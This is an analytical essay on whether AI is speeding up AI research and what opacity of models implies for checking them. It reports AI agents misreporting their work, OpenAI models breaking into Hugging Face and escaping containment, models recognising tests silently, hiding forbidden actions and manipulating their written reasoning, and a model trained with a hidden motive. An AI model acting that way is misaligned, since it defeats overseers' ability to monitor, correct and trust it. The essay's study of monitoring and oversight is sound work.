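AI systems can therefore now do something they almost entirely failed to do eight months earlier. This is a large change, and it refutes the view that such puzzles were beyond language models, but it doesn't show that progress accelerated. Percentage scores tend to follow an S-curve, because a model gains little while nearly everything is too hard for it and gains quickly once much of the test comes within reach. Suppose a model's odds of success grew by the same factor every month and took it from 1% to 79% in eight months. After four months it would have scored only 16%. It would have gained 15 points in the first half of the period and 63 in the second, although the underlying improvement was steady.

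The same model scored 70.3% in one run and 100% in another, and only the setup around it differed. Comparing a March score on one setup with a November score on another would therefore partly measure the difference between setups.

### Tests on real work

Epoch also tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work and had people grade the results. The models did worse than the benchmarks suggested they would. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (entry for 17 November 2026) reports that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they roughly tie on the index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had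 trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

This is a small test by one organisation, and an 82% average would have been remarkable a few years ago. But two models that tie on the index differ by 17 points on this test, so the index can miss large differences between models. Epoch would have to repeat the test on later models to learn how fast they are improving.

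### Tests on open-ended research

An intelligence explosion needs AI that can do AI research, including the parts that no program can score. The evidence behind Kapoor and Narayanan's view that agents struggle with such work comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The study used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting shifts in the data given to a model for tabular data.

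An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got each paper's research question, but not the paper. It had six days, $3,000 to run the model, graphics processors for experiments, and internet access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. It improves on ordinary benchmarks because the agent cannot look up the answer and the graders have already spent months on the question.

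| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, which surprised most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand. Their judgement was much worse. They started with sensible hypotheses similar to the human authors', but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead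 of starting again. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote the study, had already argued publicly that AI's effects will come slowly. However, the researchers released the reviews for others to check, and a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. The study doesn't cover the stronger models released since, and Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended in this way.

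A larger study found the same gap in other sciences. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most of them from American national laboratories, for 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each tried all 15. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

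One failed item was enough to fail a condition. GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and one of the nine agents being graded. It had the best integrity record, passing on 11 of 15 papers, but this lead deserves some caution because a model may be lenient towards its own work. Leniency could not explain why every agent, including GPT-6 Astra, failed overall.

Agents do far better when a computer can score the result. Clark describes a test in which Anthropic asks its models to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a 2.9-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Clark thinks AI research consists mostly of such engineering, and that systems with few original ideas could still improve themselves, though more slowly. He puts the chance of AI research with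 no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. This forecast depends a good deal on whether AI research is mostly engineering, which neither study establishes.

### What the companies report about their own research

Companies can measure how much of their research AI already does. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Automation rose very quickly, but its effect on the pace of research could be modest. If the 26% took staff no time and they did everything else at their old speed, the same people could do about 1.35 times as much work (1/0.74). The real figure could be higher, because AI also helps with the other 74%, or lower, because supervision takes time.

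OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how long AI agents run. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000.

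An agent's workday is not equivalent to a person's, however. Agents work quickly but can spend hours on something that turns out to be useless. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these figures.

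Google DeepMind looked directly at the pace of AI progress and found no significant speed-up. According to a report by Decrypt in October 2026, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

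In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, nonetheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. His remark may reflect what happened after October, but both statements could also be true of the same period. If new ideas keep getting harder to find, progress would slow without AI's help, so AI can do a large and growing share of the work while progress only stays on its old trend. A company can therefore depend heavily on AI for its research without being close to an intelligence explosion.

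Researchers' own impressions are less reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimates were that AI tools increased the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by 3 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people in earlier studies had overestimated the effect.

Even an accurate figure for productivity would leave the effect on progress uncertain. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that a large rise in the amount of code implies a much smaller rise in the speed of research, although some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic believes overall progress would double only if the productivity gain were around 40-fold, about ten times the gain it observes. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough. These thresholds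 differ by a factor of eight, so with the same survey result, a doubling could be very close or still far off.

### Has progress sped up?

The most direct evidence of a change in the rate of AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their main finding, that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

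That figure depends on which models are compared and where the analyst places the break between the slow and fast periods. The last two rows of the table are Anthropic's earlier estimates, as given in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
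| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic, with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.86 times |
| Anthropic, with the break at Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.28 times |

The 4.28 figure is the least reliable one here. It comes from the two months between Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April, so one unusually good model accounts for most of it. The 1.4 figure is harder to dismiss. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

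Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is running at 1.9 times its old rate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without its help the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain. Outsiders can't do much to check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors.

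AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion was narrower, since it covers well-specified tasks, where agents already do best. I still think METR's conclusion is the strongest evidence so far that AI has begun to speed up AI research at one company. The people who reached it had inside access and were not paid by Anthropic, and the main interval excludes a speed-up of 1, meaning no change.

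Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. An estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, is close to the twofold threshold but doesn't settle whether it has been met.

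Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Nobody has measured whether it compounds, because comparing one period with an earlier one gives only a single change in the rate. If progress stays at 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic will make about 1.9 years' worth of old-style progress in the next year. If the rate instead rises by the same factor each year, Anthropic will make as much as 3.6 years' worth in the next year and 6.9 in the year after. Both scenarios fit the data up to October 2026. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which means compounding is possible but doesn't show that it is likely.

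### How much data an observer would need

Li and colleagues also show how much warning of an explosion their ideal observer, who sees every improvement and knows the starting rate, would get. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, and each one multiplies the quality of AI software by the same factor. Under steady exponential growth they arrive at a constant average rate. In an explosion, each improvement makes the next arrive a little sooner. The observer also knows how strong the acceleration would be. For a 5% chance of error, the number of improvements needed is roughly

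*n* = 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the amount by which each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate. With the values of λ and β from Chan and colleagues' worked example, ℓ is 0.39 times the natural logarithm of the improvement factor.

Suppose each improvement makes software 1% better. The logarithm of 1.01 is 0.00995, so ℓ is 0.0039 and *n* is about 129 (the exact answer is 130). By then software would be about 3.6 times as good as at the start, and on average 6.6 months would have passed. The model's explosion would still be ten months away, so the warning would come early enough to be useful.

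Warning comes much later if progress arrives in large jumps. If each improvement doubles the quality of the software, the observer needs only nine improvements, but by then the software is 512 times better and about 17 months have passed. On average, less than two months remain. Real outsiders are closer to this case, because they learn about progress mostly when a company releases a new model. Li and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that not knowing the starting rate raises the number of improvements needed by about 60%.

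This test compares steady growth only with growth that accelerates continually from the beginning of the record. Real observers must allow for a single jump in the growth rate, such as the one better training methods seem to have produced in 2024. A jump would also look different from steady growth, so an observer who considered only the test's two options could mistake it for an explosion, in which progress feeds on itself.

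Even an observer who correctly identified an explosion couldn't date it precisely. If each improvement doubles quality, the model's explosion comes after 19 months on average, with a 5% chance that it comes before 10 months and a 5% chance that it comes after 32. The uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time left. If there is a fixed delay before each improvement reaches the AI systems doing the research, the model no longer has an explosion date, much as with Ord's minimum generation time. With a three-month delay, the total number of doublings in quality would itself double about every six months in the long run.

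### The claims and their measurements

The table lists each main claim about the singularity with the relevant measurements as of early December 2026.

| Claim | Measurement that bears on it | Present reading |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change: progress follows a smooth curve that people can project forward | Whether time horizons and index scores stay on one trend | Both trends became steeper in 2024, and Anthropic's did so again after October 2025 |
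| Event horizon: people cannot foresee what follows superhuman intelligence | The accuracy of written forecasts made equally far ahead in different years | No clear reading, and no system is yet superhuman in general |
| AI already surpasses people in general | Expert grading of whole pieces of work | Not yet: none of six leading models met one research group's standard for its staff |
| AI can do AI research without people | The share of research that AI completes alone, and expert grades for open-ended research | 26% at Anthropic with high-level supervision; the original authors rejected both papers that agents wrote |
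| AI has begun to speed up AI research | The change in the rate of progress, and how much of it AI caused | About 1.9 times at Anthropic and 1.4 times across developers; Google DeepMind found no significant change in October |
| Intelligence explosion: the speed-up sustains itself | Doubling times that shorten repeatedly without extra computing power or staff, and *r* above 1 | Unknown: there is one recent acceleration, not a series, and estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1 |
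| Institutions set the pace of change | Growth, productivity and employment after AI becomes capable | AI use has so far spread faster than its effects on profits and jobs |

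## What follows from not understanding how the models work

Researchers can measure what AI systems do much better than they can explain how the systems do it. On its interpretability research website, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic calls it surprising that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Many people go much further and conclude that the models must be alien minds, be out of control, or show that the singularity has begun.

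Well-known writers have made parts of this argument, usually with more care than the popular version. In his 2015 Wait But Why essay *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, Tim Urban compared people facing superintelligence to a chimp looking at a skyscraper. The chimp can learn what a skyscraper is but cannot grasp that anyone built it. Urban wrote that "we will never be able to even comprehend the things" that a machine two steps above us could do, even if it tried to explain them. His argument rests on the size of the gap in ability and doesn't depend on opacity. On his account, a superintelligence with fully documented code would baffle us just as much.

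*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published in September by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes AI as "grown more than designed" and compares studying it to neuroscience. Researchers can discover small mechanisms inside a model, but its overall action "evades a description we can fully understand". Pachocki also expects AI progress to lead to recursive self-improvement, though he bases that expectation on OpenAI's internal results. He concludes that developers need better monitoring and should be ready to slow down.

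In the podcast interview released on 6 December 2026, Sam Altman said, "Things that we can't understand may also be harder for us to control." According to Sanders, Altman wanted governments to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, so that people can still make good predictions. Altman thought the limit need not be permanent, because people will get smarter too.

### Four kinds of ignorance

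The popular inference uses "understand" for at least four different things.

| Question | Example | How people try to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How does a model compute a given answer? | Why did it choose this word? | Interpretability research |
| What will the model do in new situations? | Will it keep to its instructions on a real company's network? | Tests and monitoring |
| What will a more powerful model be able to do? | Will next year's model design better chips? | Extrapolation from earlier models |
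| What will the world be like after superintelligence? | Will people still govern themselves? | Economics, history and philosophical argument |

Someone who cannot answer one of these questions may still know a good deal about another. People took aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Doctors could still predict its effects because so many patients had taken it. Similarly, anyone can test a model on ten thousand sums and use the results to predict how often it will get similar sums right, without knowing how it adds.

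Predictions based on tests become less reliable the more a new situation differs from those tests. Pachocki writes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalisation, or how a model extends what it has learned to unfamiliar cases. For example, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people but exceeded other limits on what they were supposed to do.

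Even so, developers can predict some things about models they have not yet built. The first stage of training, pretraining, teaches a model to predict text. Developers measure its success with a number called the loss, or log-perplexity:

*L* = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*n*

Here *n* is the number of text fragments in a test set, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the fragments that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.7 means the model typically gave the right fragment a probability of about 50%.

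Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, calls pretraining "less interpretable" than ordinary software design but still proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company can therefore roughly predict its next model's general strength without being able to explain most of its current model's answers.

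Knowing a model's general strength does not tell us which specific abilities it will have, however. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but admits "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model gains from later reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

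The rate at which loss falls can also change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the losses OpenAI published for 13 models, measured on text from the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since. A forecaster who extended the old trend would have expected a drop from 0.70 to 0.68 to take eleven months, when at the new rate it would take less than seven weeks.

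Knowing exactly what the next model could do would not settle the fourth question, because the answer also depends on what governments, companies and voters do. Nielsen pointed out that people who know little about a future machine's abilities can still predict that it will obey physical limits such as the speed of light. Not understanding how today's models work therefore does little to support Vinge's thesis that humans cannot foresee what follows superhuman intelligence. That thesis needs an argument about minds greater than our own.

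### How a model adds 36 and 59

Interpretability researchers have made progress on the first question. Their main obstacle is that a typical neuron in a language model responds to many unrelated things, because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. They found that certain combinations of neurons, which they call features, often correspond to a single idea. Dario Amodei reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He suspects that even a small model contains a billion or more concepts.

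A list of features does not explain how the model uses them, so *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Its method, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, replaces parts of the model with more readable components that behave approximately the same way. Researchers can then graph which features strengthen or weaken which others as the model produces a particular answer. They check the graph by suppressing or swapping features in the original model and seeing whether its output changes as expected.

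When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths at once. One path approximates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other path handles only the last digits, and a feature for adding a 6 to a 9 activates one for a sum that ends in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The same last-digit feature was active in text that contained no explicit sums. In a list of academic references, it helped the model predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the right answer is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. This is strong evidence that they had labelled the feature correctly, because the last digit changed as the label implies.

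When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but it doesn't match the two paths in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, while its ability to do arithmetic develops separately. A model's account of its own reasoning can therefore be plausible but wrong.

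The method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even they capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The readable replacement for the model is imperfect, and the method does not explain why the model moves information between particular words. Each graph accounts for only one fragment of output, and an AI agent can produce hundreds of thousands of fragments in a day. The results show that people can understand parts of a model but are far from explaining a whole one.

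### From full explanations to readable summaries

Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had spent most of its history mainly trying to understand models' mechanisms fully, but over the past year had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of those mechanisms had proved difficult, and the team also had practical reasons for the change. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Investigators also increasingly have to find out why a model attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up a forbidden action.

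Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues describe moving from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems they could tackle directly, using experiments to check their progress, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Nanda began a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model recognised that it was being tested.

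One of the newer tools turns a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system made from three copies of the same model. Researchers take a set of internal numbers, called activations, from the first copy. The second copy turns the activations into a written description, and the third uses only that description to reconstruct them. Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstruction is close, so the descriptions have to carry information about the activations.

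The tool's results suggest that models often recognise tests without mentioning it. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, 16% of the tool's descriptions showed signs that Claude recognised the test, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a popular programming benchmark and less than 1% in real conversations whose users had agreed to share them. The low figure for real conversations suggests that the tool's findings of suspicion are not just random errors. However, test problems also differ from ordinary conversations in subject, which could account for part of the gap.

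Anthropic also tried the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have one hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data, an auditor using the tool identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. That is a large improvement, but an auditor who misses the motive at least 85% of the time cannot certify that a model is safe.

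The descriptions can also be false. In one example from Anthropic, a description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. The training method probably allows such errors because a roughly correct description can still help to reconstruct the activations. If the text mentioned a black coat, "white jacket" might lead to similar numbers. Researchers can check a claim about the text by rereading the text, but they can't check a claim about the model's reasoning this way, so they look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. The tool also takes too much computation to run on every fragment of a long task. Lindsey nonetheless considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly, because models' written reasoning may come to reveal less of their thinking.

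Simpler tools are also improving. The Jacobian lens reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation by estimating how small changes there would affect what comes later. The original version averages these estimates over many positions in text, including some very noisy ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the activity into groups and mostly discard those that give poor readings. In their tests, this revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

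### Opacity does not cause an intelligence explosion

A program can be transparent and still improve itself. A compiler is a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language that it translates. If they add a way of producing faster code, they can run the compiler on itself and get a faster compiler. Anyone can read every line of its code. The improvement soon stops because the new compiler can't find further methods, not because it is transparent. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described another transparent program, which would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change was beneficial. Nobody has built a powerful version.

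A program can also be opaque without improving. Nobody has fully explained the weights of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in full in 2019, and the model is exactly as capable now as it was then. Opacity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an intelligence explosion. Whether automated research would speed itself up depends largely on *r*, the returns to research effort, which people could calculate without explaining any of a model's answers.

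Not understanding the models may even slow progress. Pachocki describes AI research as largely experimental and says the results of large training runs sometimes surprise the people who planned them. Researchers who understood their models better could avoid some failed runs. Amodei expects interpretability to bring commercial advantages too, especially in industries that need explanations for decisions. Better understanding could therefore bring an intelligence explosion closer, contrary to the popular inference.

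A system can be under control even if nobody understands how it works. A bank cannot read its employees' minds, so it limits their access, requires second signatures and audits the accounts. OpenAI shut down the models that broke into Hugging Face even though it could not explain their weights. But its containment had already failed, so this kind of control depends on how well people design the safeguards.

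The claim that the models are alien is harder to dismiss, but their opacity is poor evidence for it, since nobody can read a friend's thoughts from their neurons either. Pachocki gives a better reason. Training differs so much from the process that produced human minds that nobody should assume a model will share human principles. The evidence from the addition experiment is mixed. The model combined a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit, which is not how schools teach addition, but it had also memorised the sums of single digits, as many people do.

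### Checking systems that build their successors

Poor understanding of a model matters most when people have to decide whether to trust it. Amodei argues that if developers cannot see how a model works, they cannot reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. Testing is not enough, because a deceptive model might behave well during the test. He compares such testing to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may reveal something but is not a reliable way to find out.

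Amodei's remedy is an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably detect a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers could scan a model, retrain it and scan it again to check whether the retraining had worked. In an early experiment, one team deliberately gave a model a fault and several other teams tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, some using interpretability tools.

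Self-improvement makes the problem more serious. If an AI system does most of the work of building its successor, people need to know whether the successor is safe and whether the first system did the work honestly. Suppose each new generation has a 5% chance of a serious fault. If checks catch 80% of such faults, 1% of generations have an unnoticed fault, and the chance of at least one over 20 generations is about 18%. If checks catch 98%, that chance falls to about 2%. This calculation treats the generations as independent, which may be too optimistic, because a faulty system could weaken the checks on the next one.

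The usual checks on models are becoming less reliable as they become more important. Besides testing models, OpenAI relies heavily on reading their written reasoning. It tries not to reward or punish that reasoning directly, so that models have no direct incentive from training to hide bad intentions in it. Pachocki reports that this method is weakening for three reasons. The reasoning increasingly overlaps with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers often have to supervise. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

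Amodei wrote in 2025 that he would bet strongly on a reliable scan of AI models within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On those dates, such systems would arrive at least three years before a reliable way to check them. To narrow the gap, he called for more interpretability research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on exports of chips to China. He hoped the export controls would give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability.

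One objection to Amodei's programme is that a complete scan may not be achievable in time to be useful. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, but that year is only weeks away and the company's own team has given priority to more limited aims. This is a strong objection to the timetable, but it doesn't undermine the need for checks. Amodei wrote that every advance helps, though he conceded that there was still "a gap from abstract theory to practical value".

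People can also make things safe without fully understanding them. Amodei calls the present lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", but engineers built steam engines for more than a century before anyone developed thermodynamics, and doctors relied on aspirin before anyone knew how it worked. These examples weaken his historical claim more than his argument, because steam engines and aspirin do not behave differently when tested or design their successors, as AI models might.

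Observing models from the outside has also revealed more than Amodei expected. He wrote in 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world situations, because researchers could not catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts. Since then, according to Lindsey, AI systems have attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators can discover such acts from ordinary records, but tools for looking inside a model can help them learn why it acted as it did. They need to know this because carelessness and deliberate deception require different remedies.

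Scanning a model for faults could also give developers false confidence. If they trained the model until the scan stopped finding faults, they might remove the faults or teach the model to represent them in a way the scan missed. OpenAI avoids supervising its models' written reasoning for a similar reason. A scan would be most trustworthy if developers kept it out of training and used it only as a final check, but a failed check would then reveal a problem without directly fixing it.

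Pachocki proposes tying the pace of development to understanding. Companies would agree on a limit based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross it until they reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading models' written reasoning. Kaplan also wants to prevent self-improvement without human oversight but thinks loss has drawbacks as a basis for the limit. Lorica explains that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

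Davidmanheim points out that the companies' figures are also not directly comparable. Anthropic's models split text into more fragments than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per fragment. If a passage has a total loss of 7, a model that splits it into 10 fragments has a loss of 0.70 per fragment, while one that splits it into 14 has a loss of 0.50, although both predict the passage equally well. Companies could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

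A limit on loss also wouldn't show how much of the research people still supervise. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing AI systems' share of AI research, how well people oversee those systems, and how companies divide their computing power. The first two figures are most useful together, because if AI's share rises quickly while oversight doesn't improve, people are losing the ability to check the next generation of models, even if its loss and benchmark scores match predictions.
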